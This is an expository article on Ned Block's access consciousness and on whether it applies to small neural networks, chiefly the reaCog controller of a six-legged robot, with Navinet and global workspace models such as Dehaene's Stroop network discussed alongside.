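# Access consciousness in minimal neural networks

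## Block's distinction between access and experience

Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), the philosopher Ned Block distinguished it from phenomenal consciousness, which is the felt character of experience, such as what it is like to taste wine or have a toothache. People usually have both at once. A driver who sees a red light experiences red and can also brake, mention the light to her passenger, or conclude that she will be late. Because access depends on what information does inside a system, one can look for it in systems far simpler than a brain, including very small artificial neural networks, without addressing whether they have experiences.

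In *How and to what end may consciousness contribute to action?*, Cruse and Schilling (2013) described reaCog, a network of simple units that controls a six-legged robot. The network turns numbers from sensors in the legs into motor commands that make the robot walk. If one leg ends up so far back that lifting it would tip the robot over, the network tries an unusual step on an internal model of the body. When the step works there, the robot makes it. An engineer can describe all of this in terms of numbers and connections, but Cruse and Schilling asked whether words for mental states also apply. For example, did the robot attend to the leg or intend the step, and was the information about the leg conscious in any sense? They wanted to test the words, not build a conscious machine. A verbal definition of "intention" leaves room for interpretation, and a working simulation makes it possible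 to check what the definition covers and what it misses.

### The definition

Block called consciousness a "mongrel concept" because the word refers to several different things. He compared it with "degree of heat", a term that some seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence used for both heat and temperature. They found heat source A hotter than source B when they tested whether each could melt paraffin, but B hotter when they measured how much ice each could melt in a given time. Block thought much of the writing on consciousness conflated different concepts in a similar way.

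He declined to define phenomenal consciousness, and only pointed to it with a synonym ("experience") and with examples such as seeing, smelling and being in pain. Access consciousness he did define. A state is access-conscious if, because one has the state, a representation of its content meets these conditions:

- Reasoning: it is "poised for use as a premise in reasoning".
- Action: it is "poised for rational control of action".
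- Speech: it is "poised for rational control of speech".

Block's three conditions are together sufficient for access consciousness, but he does not require control of speech, because he wants chimpanzees and other animals without language to count as having access-conscious states. He treats access as a cluster concept in which the ability to report has the smallest weight, even though report is often the best practical guide. It is less clear how strictly he requires each of the other two conditions, availability for reasoning and for the rational control of action.

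"Poised" means ready for use, so the content need not be in use at the moment. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* interprets being poised as a kind of disposition. The word "rational" excludes cases in which information influences behaviour but the person cannot use it sensibly.

Block uses the phrase "in virtue of" to tie the availability of the content to the state, but the phrase needed further analysis. Suppose that an unconscious state causes a second state with the same content, and that this second state feeds into reasoning. The unconscious state then seems to meet the criterion for access consciousness only because of the second state. Block, who got the puzzle from the philosopher Paul Horwich, answered that a state should not count if it makes its content available only by way of another state, but he did not work out the full analysis. This unresolved problem arises easily in a layered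 network, because nearly every signal reaches the output through further units.

Access is also relative to a system. A state is access-conscious because of the role that a representation of its content plays among the system's parts, so nobody could find access by inspecting a single unit or module in isolation. A thought can also be accessible at one time and not at another, just as Block's car is accessible to him now but not later, when his wife has it.

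### Later wordings

Block reworded his definition of access consciousness several times, and some versions apply to more systems than others. In 1997 he used a shorter version, in which a representation is access-conscious if it is poised for global control. In *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness* (2001), Block admitted that the longer list in his 1995 definition was more cumbersome, but said it had the advantage of not ascribing consciousness to simple devices that happen to have global control.

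In *Concepts of Consciousness*, Block revised his original article in response to the same worry. The philosopher David Chalmers had proposed "directly available for global control" as a definition. Block objected that a slug would meet this definition, since it too has some machinery for controlling whatever resources it has. Under Block's new definition, a representation is access-conscious if it is "broadcast for free use in reasoning" and for direct "rational" control of action. He now lists reporting as one kind of action.

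Block replaced "poised" with "broadcast" because critics had pointed out that being poised is a standing readiness, whereas an experience is something that happens. He wanted access to be as close as possible to an information-processing image of experience. He took the word from the psychologist Bernard Baars, whose theory describes a global workspace of limited capacity that sends its current content to many specialised processes at once. In *Two neural correlates of consciousness*, Block (2005) listed the "consumer" systems that receive this content: memory, perceptual categorisation, reasoning, planning, the evaluation of alternatives, decision-making, the voluntary direction of attention and, more generally, the rational control of action. In a later paper, *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, he preferred the term "cognitive accessibility"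 and warned against equating it with report. A patient who has lost all language, or all control of the body, can report nothing, but there is no reason to think that the patient's conscious states have vanished.

The slug is a problem for anyone who hopes to find access consciousness in a walking robot. The robot easily meets Chalmers's definition, but meeting Block's depends largely on whether anything in the network can properly be called "reasoning" and "rational".

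### Cases that pull the two apart

Blindsight is a natural candidate for access without experience. Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex have blind areas in their visual field. If an experimenter flashes a line in one of these areas and asks what they saw, they say "nothing". Yet some of them can reliably guess whether the line was vertical or horizontal when told to guess.

Block does not count blindsight as access. Information from the blind field affects the patient's guess, but the patient cannot use it as a premise in reasoning or act on it unprompted. A thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind field. This example comes from the psychologist Anthony Marcel, and Block admits that it takes some poetic licence, because these patients probably could not make out the shape of a glass. So if the patient is right about seeing nothing, both experience and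 access are missing.

Block invented superblindsight to separate access from experience. In this thought experiment, a blindsight patient learns to prompt himself, without an experimenter or a short list of options. He announces that there is a horizontal line in his blind field. The knowledge pops into his head the way the answer to a problem sometimes does. He can reason from it, act on it and talk about it, but he insists that it is nothing like seeing. If he is right, the content is access-conscious without any visual experience of it.

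The patient's thought about the line may well have a feel of its own, but Block's claim is about the perceptual state that produces the thought. This is in tension with his own revision of the definition, because the perceptual state seems to make its content available only through the thought. But ordinary seeing also works by producing beliefs, so a reading of the definition strict enough to exclude superblindsight might also exclude normal vision.

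Superblindsight does not seem to exist, and Block followed up several leads without finding a case. He claims only that it is conceivable. He says the same of a robot that is computationally identical to a person but whose silicon brain supports no experience, though he admits that this claim is very controversial. A ranking in one of his notes is more useful for simple machines. It gives the real blindsight patient poor access, the superblindsighter medium access, and most people really high-quality access. Whether a given network has access might therefore be a matter of degree.

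Block also gives an everyday example of experience without access. Someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a deafening pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. On Block's reading, this person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. The evidence is introspective, and when Block retold the story with a jackhammer, he conceded that the impression of having heard it all along might be a false memory.

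Block used the distinction to expose a fallacy. Several writers had argued that because consciousness is missing in blindsight and the patient does not reach for the water, the function of consciousness must be to let information guide action. But access is missing too, and its absence is enough to explain the failure to reach. The same mistake can be made in reverse with robots, by treating evidence that a network uses information flexibly, which is evidence about access, as evidence about what the network feels. Critics have disputed the distinction from the start. Kobes (1995), in *Access and what it is like*, denied that the cases show any separation, and Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, treat access and phenomenality as two necessary conditions for consciousness. Sergent and de Vignemont (2026), in *Consciousness*,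 describe a debate that is still intense over Block's claim that experience overflows access.

### What access enables

Block's definition comes from a philosophical argument and gives a modeller little to build. Cleeremans (2005), in *Computational correlates of consciousness*, asked what each kind of consciousness does for the system that has it. On his account, the content of an access-conscious state is available for verbal report and for high-level processes such as judgment, reasoning, and the planning and guiding of action. He attributes these abilities to global accessibility, meaning that multiple systems can use a conscious representation in a way that they cannot use an unconscious one. This allows flexible, adaptive control of behaviour. He also takes up a suggestion by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache that a shared workspace lets an organism simulate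 its intentions, at less risk than acting them out in the real world. The robot that tests a step on its body model before taking it does a simple version of this.

Cleeremans works with four notions, which he takes from Block. Besides access and phenomenal consciousness there are monitoring consciousness, meaning thoughts about one's own sensations as distinct from the sensations themselves, and self-consciousness, meaning thoughts about oneself. He connects monitoring with metacognition, which is cognition about one's own cognitive states. Cruse and Schilling, citing him, reduce the four to three: phenomenal consciousness, access consciousness and metacognition. Self-consciousness drops out as a separate heading, which is no great loss for a machine that walks. What remains is a workable checklist for access:

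- planning and guiding action
- verbal report
- reasoning

Metacognition needs a separate check because a system could plan a step well without representing that it is planning. Cleeremans observes that most computational models of consciousness address access consciousness rather than phenomenal consciousness.

### Units, weights and loops

A *unit* in an artificial neural network holds one number, its activation. A *weight* is the strength of a connection between units. A unit updates its activation by multiplying each incoming activation by the weight of that connection, adding up the results, and applying a simple rule, such as cutting off anything below 0 or above 1. Positive weights excite the receiving unit and negative weights inhibit it. Many networks learn by changing their weights, but a designer can also fix them in advance, as Cruse and Schilling do in their walking controller.

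If signals run only from input to output, the present input determines the output. In a *recurrent network*, the connections form loops, so the present state also depends on earlier states. This gives the network a modest kind of memory even when its weights don't change.

A *winner-take-all network* is a recurrent network whose units inhibit one another until only one stays active. Take three units, A, B and C. Each excites itself with weight 1.5 and inhibits the other two with weight −0.5, and activations stay between 0 and 1:

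$$a_i^{\text{new}} = \min\left(1, \max\left(0,\; 1.5\,a_i - 0.5\sum_{j \neq i} a_j\right)\right)$$

Start them at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. After one step A has 1.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.5. The same sum for C comes out at −0.1, which the rule turns into 0. The rest goes like this:

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
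| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A started only slightly ahead of B but ended with all the activation. If B had started at 0.65, B would have won. The selection results from mutual inhibition, and no unit compares the three values or picks the largest.

Competition of this kind also appears in accounts of human access. Following Dehaene, Block holds that representations compete for broadcast in a winner-take-all process. He cites an experiment in which Dehaene and colleagues showed people two targets in a rapid stream of images. When the targets were 260 milliseconds apart, people often missed the second. When asked to rate its visibility on a continuous scale, they almost always rated it as either seen or unseen, rather than somewhere in the middle.

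Once the three-unit network reaches (1, 0, 0), it stays there. If B is raised to 0.2, inhibition from A drives it back to 0 on the next step, while A remains at 1. An *attractor state* is a state that a network settles into and returns to after a small disturbance. This network has three, one for each possible winner. Cruse and Schilling use attractor states in the walking controller to keep behaviour steady. The controller can treat a sensory signal differently depending on whether a leg is swinging or standing, and the attractor state keeps it from responding to input that does not fit what it is doing. But the attractor state can also block a signal or movement that would solve the robot's problem.

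## reaCog, a network that walks and plans ahead

reaCog has an older part and a newer part. The older part, Walknet, is a model of how stick insects walk. It responds to the sensors in the legs and has no way of looking ahead. To this Cruse and Schilling added a model of the body and a small search network that takes over when walking gets stuck.

Their robot, Hector, has 22 degrees of freedom, meaning 22 quantities that can vary independently. Three joints in each of its six legs provide 18, and extra actuators along the body axis provide the other four, as Schilling, Paskarbeit and colleagues (2013) explain in *A hexapod walker using a heterarchical architecture for action selection*. Six numbers describe the body's position and orientation, so the controller has 16 left to settle at every moment. Cruse and Schilling later simulated the planning part on a walker with leg joints only, which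 has 18 degrees of freedom and leaves 12 to settle (Schilling and Cruse, 2017, *ReaCog, a Minimal Cognitive Controller Based on Recruitment of Reactive Systems*).

### Six leg controllers

Each leg has its own controller with two main modules. The *Swing-net* lifts the leg and carries it forward. The *Stance-net* keeps the foot on the ground and pushes the body along. A swing begins when the leg reaches its rearmost position, and a stance begins when the foot touches the ground.

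The Swing-net contains three units, one for each joint. It stores target angles for the end of the step but no path for the foot. The units combine the target angles with the current joint angles, the joints move, and the sensors send back the new angles. If a twig knocks the leg sideways in mid-swing, the next command starts from the leg's new position.

Neighbouring controllers exchange a few signals about what their legs are doing. The rules for this exchange come from experiments on walking stick insects, and they change how far back a leg moves before its stance ends. For example, while a hind leg is in the air, one rule moves this point further back for the middle leg on the same side, so the middle leg stays on the ground longer.

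The robot walks in patterns known from insects, although no unit stores a gait. These patterns change with walking speed and include the tripod gait, in which three legs swing while the other three carry the body. Walknet is the best-tested part of the architecture. Schilling and Cruse cite simulations and robot tests in which it controlled walking at different speeds, around curves, over obstacles and very large gaps, and after the loss of a leg.

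### Motivation units

Something has to decide which module controls the leg. Each module has a *motivation unit*, whose activation $m$ lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies the module's output:

$$\text{motor command} = m \times \text{module output}$$

The module's effect is proportional to $m$, from none at $m = 0$ to full at $m = 1$. The swing and stance units of a leg form a winner-take-all pair, and signals from the leg influence which unit wins. For instance, ground contact excites the stance unit, which then wins.

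Other motivation units act on whole groups of modules. There is one for each leg, one for walking in general, one for walking forward and one for walking backward. The walking unit and the six leg units are active during both forward and backward walking, while the forward and backward units are never active together. The legs have a total of 24 stored end positions for swings and stances, 12 of which are active in each walking direction. Cruse and Schilling call this arrangement a heterarchy because, unlike in a tree, the groups overlap and the connections run both ways.

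The stable patterns of active units are the attractor states mentioned earlier. Because of them, touching a certain sense organ on a leg makes the leg lift higher during a swing but not during a stance, and a leg can step backward only when the robot is walking backward. This last restriction rules out the backward step that would end the deadlock described below.

### Navinet

The 2013 version of reaCog also includes Navinet, a navigation network that uses motivation units to switch memories on and off. Cruse and Wehner (2011) built it in *No Need for a Cognitive Map* to find out whether ants and bees need an internal map of their surroundings to navigate. Navinet has a path integrator, which keeps a running record of the distance and direction from the nest (the current vector), and separate memories for food sources and landmarks, but no map. Eight motivation units control these parts.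 Some stand for pairs of alternatives, such as heading out or heading home, and food source A or food source B.

A memory can affect the walking direction only if the right units are active. For example, the memory of a landmark that the agent learned on the way out to A has an effect only when both the "outbound" and "source A" units are active. In one simulation, the agent came across an outbound landmark on its way home, and the landmark had no effect.

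The most striking result is a shortcut. Suppose that food source A lies 30 metres east of the nest and source B lies 40 metres north of it. The agent has visited each from the nest but has never travelled between them. It walks to A and finds no food. This lowers the activation of the unit for A, and the unit for B wins. The path integrator then subtracts the current vector from the stored vector for B, with east as the first number and north as the second:

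$$(0, 40) - (30, 0) = (-30, 40)$$

The agent sets off 30 metres west and 40 metres north, which takes it straight to B. Navinet does not use the stored vector for A to calculate this route, and it cannot subtract one stored food location from another. A's position affects the calculation only because the agent is standing there. Navinet still finds the kind of shortcut that researchers have usually treated as the mark of a cognitive map.

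When a landmark and the path integrator point in different directions, the landmark takes priority. Each landmark's direction starts with a weight of 1, which falls to 0.5 over ten steps and drops to zero after fifteen, so a newly seen landmark can take over from an older one. If no landmark is active, the path integrator takes control again.

Cruse and Wehner also simulated an experiment in which Randolf Menzel and colleagues caught honeybees at a feeder and released them somewhere else. The real bees first flew in the direction that would have taken them home from the feeder. They then searched in loops, and most eventually turned and flew straight to the hive. Menzel's group thought that the bees had consulted a map when they turned. The simulated bee did much the same without a map, because it came across a familiar landmark with a stored direction during its search. Some real bees flew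 to the feeder first, and these are harder to explain. Navinet can reproduce their route if the "inbound" and "outbound" units take turns being active, but Cruse and Wehner had no explanation for why that would happen only in these bees. They also left out learning, and switched memories on or off by hand.

Later field experiments support the basic mechanism in ants. In *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, ants took new shortcuts between known feeding places while walking in channels that hid all familiar landmarks. Researchers still dispute whether bees have a map. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) showed in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* that bumblebees can keep several path-integration vectors in long-term memory, which fits Navinet's separate stores. Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, still argues that honeybees have a landscape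 memory with a metric layout. Navinet shows that a network can produce several map-like behaviours without a map, but bees might still have one.

### The body model

Leg controllers that act mostly on local information can handle a good deal of walking but have trouble with tight curves, where the inner and outer legs have to move very differently. Cruse and Schilling therefore gave the robot a *body model*, a recurrent network that represents the robot's geometry. Six of its seven parts represent one leg each in detail, and the seventh represents the whole body, with each leg reduced to an arrow pointing to its foot.

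During normal walking, a signal pulls the model's simulated body like a puppet in the direction the robot should go, and the simulated legs standing on the ground follow. The changes in their joint angles then become the commands for the real joints. This solves the inverse problem of finding the joint movements that will produce a desired movement of the body.

The method is called Mean of Multiple Computation. The network computes the same quantity in several redundant ways, takes the average, and repeats this until the results agree. A much simplified leg shows how it works. Let the leg have three segments that cover horizontal distances of $a = 2$, $b = 4$ and $c = 3$ centimetres, so that the distance from hip to foot is $r = 9$. The network also keeps two partial sums, $p = a + b = 6$ and $q = b + c = 7$. It can now compute $a$ in two ways:

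$$a = p - b \qquad \text{and} \qquad a = r - q$$

The same goes for $b$, $c$, $p$ and $q$. Now pull the body 3 centimetres forward while the foot stays where it is, and hold $r$ at 12. The two computations of $a$ no longer agree. The first gives 6 − 4 = 2 and the second gives 12 − 7 = 5. Averaging these with the old value of 2, which keeps the change gradual, gives 3. If the network updates every quantity except $r$ like this at each step, the leg stretches to fit:

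| Step | a | b | c | a + b + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 4 | 4.33 | 11.67 |
| 3 | 3.44 | 4 | 4.44 | 11.89 |

The values approach 3.5, 4 and 4.5, which add up to 12. Unlike this example, the real model works in three dimensions and has to preserve the lengths of the segments.

The same equations also work in the other direction. When $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fixed and $r$ can vary, $r$ settles at their sum, so the network predicts the position of the foot from the positions of the segments. It can also correct a faulty sensor's reading, because the averaging pulls that reading back towards the others. Engineers often build a separate model for each of these jobs, but reaCog uses one network for all three. reaCog needs the network's ability to predict in order to plan.

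### The search network and the switch

In the 2013 design, every motivation unit is paired with a unit in a winner-take-all layer called the *attention controller*. An active motivation unit inhibits its paired unit, so a module already in use cannot be selected. Random noise gives the remaining units unequal activations, and one wins the competition. It switches on its motivation unit, which activates a module that the current context would normally keep off.

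Schilling and Cruse expanded this into three layers in 2017. When a *problem detector* detects trouble at a leg, its signal enters the first layer and spreads from unit to neighbouring unit. The units are arranged roughly like the legs on the body, so modules near the trouble are more likely to be tried first. This helps only if solutions tend to lie close to the problem, but added noise lets the search go elsewhere too. The second layer is the winner-take-all network. The third records which modules the robot has already tested and inhibits them in later rounds.

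The problem detector also flips a switch that sends motor commands to the body model instead of the real legs. The leg controllers then receive the model's predicted joint angles in place of the real ones. During this *internal simulation*, the controllers keep working as before while the real robot stands still. Five further units inhibit one another to keep the stages in order: normal walking, spreading, competition, simulation and a test on the real body.

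Cruse and Schilling use McFarland and Bösser's (1993) definition of a cognitive system as one that can plan ahead. Walknet is not cognitive by this definition because, unlike reaCog, it cannot try out an action before performing it. Maturana and Varela used a much looser definition, equating cognition with life, which would include bacteria. Other authors are much stricter and expect language or an understanding of other minds. McFarland and Bösser's definition is practical because an engineer can check whether a network meets it by looking at what the network does.

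Still, reaCog plans on a very small scale. The search switches on one additional module at a time, and the simulation covers about four seconds, or three to four steps. Schilling and Cruse compared reaCog with Langley and colleagues' list of fourteen requirements for cognitive systems. They claimed that it meets the first seven, including prediction and problem solving, and conceded that it lacks the rest, including categorising sensory input and remembering past episodes. reaCog also cannot walk and plan at the same time, because both need the body model. Schilling and Cruse suggest that a second body model, with its own connections, might remove this limit.

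Unlike most planning robots, reaCog has no separate planner. Its new layers only switch on existing modules, and Schilling and Cruse compare these layers to a parasite that depends on its host. They contrast reaCog with a four-legged robot by Bongard and colleagues, which learned a model of its own body through random movements and then used the model to find a way of walking. reaCog does not learn its body model, but Bongard's robot had only eight degrees of freedom and used its model only for prediction. A six-legged robot by Cully and colleagues adapts to damage by trying out precomputed walking patterns with its real body. reaCog can test actions in simulation first, which matters when a failed attempt means falling over.

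### A deadlock, step by step

A walking robot stays upright as long as its centre of mass lies above the area between the feet on the ground. Suppose the left hind leg has moved far back and has to swing forward, but the left middle leg and the right hind leg are too far forward to support the rear of the body without it. If the left hind leg lifts off, the robot tips backward.

The robot doesn't get into this posture during normal walking, so Schilling and Cruse had to force it. They made the left middle leg and the right hind leg land a third of a step too far forward. Real stick insects sometimes reach that far when they search for a foothold, but they can hold on with their feet and so avoid the problem. The simulation then went as follows:

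1. About six seconds into the run, the swing unit of the left hind leg became active. The problem detector checked whether the body would stay stable without that leg, found that it would not, and fired before the leg left the ground.
2. The robot stopped and the switch connected the controllers to the body model.
3. The signal spread from the left hind leg through the first search layer. The module that won the competition was a stance movement of the same leg.
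4. The body model tried it. The simulated body paused for about a second, so at first nothing happened. When it moved forward again, the left hind leg still had to lift and the simulated body became unstable.
5. The network reset the body model to the robot's actual posture and searched again. The failed module could not win a second time. This time the winner was a backward swing of the left middle leg, which normally belongs to backward walking.
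6. In the simulation the middle leg stepped back and took some of the weight, and the hind leg could then swing forward. The simulation continued for about another three seconds without trouble.
7. The switch returned control to the robot's body. The winning unit was still active, so the robot made the same backward step and went on walking.

The last step was still a test, because the body model is only an approximation. In this run, the right middle leg behaved differently on the robot than in the body model. It was close to the point where a swing begins, so a tiny movement triggered one. The other legs adjusted through the usual coupling rules, and a regular gait returned after a single step. If the robot had become unstable again, a new search would have started from its new posture.

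The search network finds only one unusual step, and Walknet handles the rest, including the changes in timing that follow when one leg steps out of turn.

In 2013 Cruse and Schilling wrote that a successful behaviour is stored in long-term memory after it has been tested on the real body. But in the 2017 version, the winning unit holds the solution only until the robot has carried it out, so a robot that got into the same posture an hour later would have to search again. To avoid this, the network would need a way for the original situation to trigger the successful module directly, which Schilling and Cruse left for later work.

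### Simulations and robot tests

When Cruse and Schilling first asked which mental terms applied to reaCog, they described its attention controller and a proposed layer of modules for words as "still quite speculative" because neither had been tested. Their 2013 claims about the robot's choice of new behaviours were therefore about an untested design, although the walking controller beneath it had already run in simulations and on robots.

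The 2017 paper tested the search network, but on a simulated robot. Schilling and Cruse ran two series of 100 simulations each. In the first, they picked one leg at random, at a random moment in the first ten seconds of walking, and made it land about 5 centimetres too far forward. Walknet's coupling rules were enough to keep the robot stable in every run, and in most runs a stable pattern returned after one further step.

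In the second series they disturbed two legs. The robot became unstable in 8 of the 100 runs, each time after a disturbance of a middle leg and the hind leg diagonally opposite. The search network found a solution in all 8. In some runs it moved the middle leg back, as in the example above, and in others the opposite hind leg. But in 2 of the 8, slowing down was enough, because a leg already in the air had time to land and support the body.

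The search solved all eight problems, but that is a small number, and the problems were all of the same type. At most six of them needed an unusual step. The result shows that the mechanism works and can find more than one way out. It provides little evidence of how often the search would succeed with other kinds of problems, such as an obstacle that the body model does not represent. The 192 runs without any instability show how rarely the robot needed to plan.

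*Lose a leg but not your head* (Schilling, 2016) applied the same idea to a simulated robot that had lost a middle leg. A single unusual step would not help, because the robot needed a new way of coordinating its remaining legs. The network tested changes to the coupling rules on the body model and found a set that produced stable walking again. An earlier extension of Walknet had also dealt with amputated legs, so the advance was finding the new rules through internal simulation.

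Work with the physical robot came later. *Decentralization and Hierarchical Organization for Control of Adaptive and Cognitive Behavior* (Schilling, 2021) applied the architecture to Hector in a climbing task and analysed it in detail in simulation. *From Adaptive Locomotion to Predictive Action Selection* (Schilling, Paskarbeit and colleagues, 2022) presented a version in which the planner starts when the walking controller fails to recover from an unstable posture. The planner tries out solutions on the body model and proposes a plan for the real robot to carry out. The approach proved feasible in three scenarios with uncertain footholds. The attention controller, which was an untested proposal in 2013, has therefore now been tested, but three demonstrations are too few to estimate its reliability.

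## Global accessibility of memory

The robot got out of its deadlock with a step that reaCog normally uses only for backward walking. Cruse and Schilling call a memory element globally accessible if the system can use it outside its usual context. They regard this accessibility as a second aspect of access consciousness in reaCog, alongside planning. The memory elements contain know-how, such as how to swing a leg, rather than facts or past events.

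The idea of global accessibility comes from Baars's global workspace theory. Information can be "available" in several ways, and reaCog may have one kind of availability without the others.

### Accessible, accessed and broadcast

Suppose a woman knows that her sister's birthday is on 3 May. The date is *accessible* while she is thinking about something else, because she could use it for many purposes. It is *accessed* when she writes it on a form, because one process is using it. It is *broadcast* when she thinks of it and many processes receive it at the same time, so that she can immediately mention it to her husband, plan a visit and realise that she has no present.

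A memory in a network is accessible if a route to some user of it could open, and it is accessed when such a route is open. It is broadcast only when many routes are open at once and carry the same content. A network that can route any memory to any one user may therefore never broadcast anything, much as a telephone exchange can connect any two callers while each call reaches only one person.

Block's definitions differ in a similar way. His 1995 definition requires only that content be ready for use, which is close to accessibility, while his later one requires that it be broadcast.

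### The cost of connecting everything

Suppose $n$ modules need to exchange information. If each has its own one-way line to every other module, the network needs $n(n-1)$ lines. If they share a workspace, each module needs one line to the workspace and one line from it, for a total of $2n$.

| Modules | Direct lines | Lines through a workspace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 30 | 12 |
| 24 | 552 | 48 |
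| 100 | 9,900 | 200 |

Linking three modules through a workspace takes as many connections as linking them directly, but with a hundred modules the workspace needs far fewer. It also reduces the number of translations when modules represent information in different formats. Each direct connection would need its own translation, for instance from vision to speech or from vision to leg movements, but with a workspace each module only has to translate to and from one common format.

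In return, the modules have to take turns, and something has to decide whose turn it is. That decision needs connections too. In the three-unit winner-take-all network described earlier, every unit inhibits every other, which again takes $n(n-1)$ connections. But its rule can take another form:

$$1.5\,a_i - 0.5\sum_{j \neq i} a_j = 2\,a_i - 0.5\sum_{j} a_j$$

The sum on the right is the same for every unit, so one extra unit can add up all the activations and send the total back. The competition therefore also needs only $2n$ connections, not counting each unit's connection to itself.

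In the table, the workspace is a single point, but in a brain it would consist of many neurons. If ten workspace units all connect to one another, they add 90 lines. For a hundred modules, that brings the total to 290, still far fewer than the 9,900 needed to connect every module directly to every other.

### A workspace made of neurons

Baars compared the workspace to a small lit stage in front of an audience of specialised processes. In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) said that only one coalition of processors sends its output to the workspace at a time. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), some researchers think that global workspace theory explains access but leaves open why broadcast should come with experience. Defenders of the theory reply that global availability is central to what people in practice mean by conscious experience, though this dispute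 does not affect the architecture.

In *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998) proposed that neurons with long fibres linking distant areas of the cortex could form such a workspace. These neurons are spread across multiple areas but are especially concentrated in some prefrontal and parietal ones. The workspace is surrounded by specialised processors for perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention.

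Only one pattern of activity can occupy the workspace at a time, and it can sustain itself after the stimulus disappears. If it leads to a bad result, another pattern, selected partly at random, replaces it. reaCog's search similarly relies on noise to produce candidates and discards those that fail.

### The Stroop simulation

In the Stroop task, people see a colour word printed in ink of another colour, such as "green" in red ink, and have to name the ink colour. This is hard because reading the word is a much stronger habit. Dehaene and colleagues built a small network to do this task, with four input units for words, four for ink colours and four output units for the naming responses. Fixed connections linked each word and each colour to the matching name, and the connections from the words were stronger.

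Above these units was a set of workspace units, with patchy, random connections to and from the processors. Workspace units influenced the units below by multiplying the signals that those units received:

$$\text{activity} = \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(S^{\text{asc}} \times F(S^{\text{desc}})\right)$$

Here $S^{\text{asc}}$ is the ordinary input to a unit and $S^{\text{desc}}$ is the signal from the workspace. The sigmoid maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. With no signal from the workspace, $F$ is 1 and leaves the input unchanged. A suppressing signal brings $F$ towards 0, and an amplifying signal raises it towards 2. In an invented example, a word unit receives an input of 3 and a colour unit an input of 2, so the word is stronger. If the workspace sets $F$ to 0.5 for words and 1.5 for colours, the products are 1.5 and 3, and the colour is stronger. reaCog's motivation units also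 multiply, but they can only scale a module's output between nothing and its full strength.

Two further signals affected the workspace. A reward signal of +1 or −1 followed each answer. After a wrong answer, it weakened the links between active workspace units, making their pattern likely to break up. A vigilance signal $V$, which set how easily workspace units became active, rose by half the remaining distance to 1 after an error and fell by a tenth of its value after a correct answer. If $V$ starts at 0.2, one error raises it to 0.6, and a correct answer then lowers it only to 0.54.

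The network first did two easy tasks. It named a colour with no word present, and it read a word while a conflicting colour was present. The direct lines were enough for both, so vigilance dropped and the workspace was not needed. Then Dehaene and colleagues switched it without warning to naming the colour while a conflicting word was present:

- At first the network kept reading the word. The errors raised vigilance, and changing patterns of activity appeared in the workspace.
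- After a search of about 30 trials, a stable pattern remained. It amplified the colour units, suppressed the word units and stayed active between trials. In repeated simulations with different starting connections, the network always found such a pattern, after roughly 5 to 50 trials.
- For a while every lapse in workspace activity led to an error, and every error brought the activity back.
- Meanwhile learning strengthened the lines from colours to names and weakened those from words. Eventually the network did the task without the workspace.

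When the network had to wait before answering, even simple colour naming needed the workspace, which helped keep the colour active after the input ended.

In the simulation, the workspace had a specific role in new or difficult tasks and in tasks with a delay. Dehaene and colleagues compared its activity with brain-imaging findings on two frontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate, which are active in effortful tasks and become less so with practice. They did not claim to have described a whole "conscious workspace". *Apophatic science* concludes more narrowly from the model's success that a network can learn the Stroop task without explicit encodings of its rules.

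The simulation is weaker as a demonstration of broadcast. Its workspace mainly sends down a setting that favours colours over words. The particular colour, such as red, still reaches the naming units through a direct connection, and the network can only name it. In the full theory, the same colour would also reach memory, evaluation and planning.

### reaCog and the neuronal workspace

Cruse and Schilling compared reaCog with the models in a review by Dehaene and Changeux (2011) and found that it had most in common with the neuronal workspace. They stressed that the workspace model they discussed is much larger, with about a hundred times as many neurons as reaCog. Unlike reaCog, it also simulates electrical spikes and several types of receptor.

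That difference does not apply to all workspace models. Changeux and Dehaene (2008), in *The Neuronal Workspace Model*, described two kinds. Some use realistic spiking neurons, arranged in columns of 80 excitatory and 40 inhibitory cells, but simulate only part of the workspace. Others, including the Stroop network, use simple units and carry out a whole task. They had not found a way to model such tasks with detailed spiking neurons. The Stroop network is the better comparison for reaCog:

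| | reaCog | Stroop network |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Weighted sums with upper and lower limits | Weighted sums with a smooth limit and multiplicative gating |
| Task | Six-legged walking, with a search when walking gets stuck | Naming words or ink colours |
| Selection | One module at a time | One workspace pattern at a time |
| Where the workspace is | Spread over the whole system, according to Cruse and Schilling | A separate set of units above the processors |
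| Learning | None in the tested search network | Reward changes the connections |

Selecting one thing at a time causes a delay that psychologists can measure in people. When someone has to respond to two signals in quick succession, the second response is delayed until the first is finished. A detailed workspace model by Zylberberg and colleagues reproduced this delay and quantitatively matched many experimental results. Cruse and Schilling argued that a winner-take-all network should show the same kind of effect, because its current winner inhibits its competitors. The three-unit network shows this effect. If no unit is active, a steady input of 0.4 takes unit B to full activation in two steps. But if A is already at 1, its inhibition of 0.5 cancels that input, and B stays at 0 until something switches A off. reaCog's units are too simple to match the human timings.

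A greater difference is that the representation that wins the competition in the neuronal workspace is the conscious content, whereas the winning unit in reaCog only selects a module. If anything in reaCog were conscious, it would be that module's own activity. Cruse and Schilling therefore see no separate place in reaCog where contents appear a second time. They take the workspace to consist of the attention controller, the switch that disconnects the motors, and the modules themselves, which are coupled through the body model and the environment.

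### Testing the claim of global accessibility

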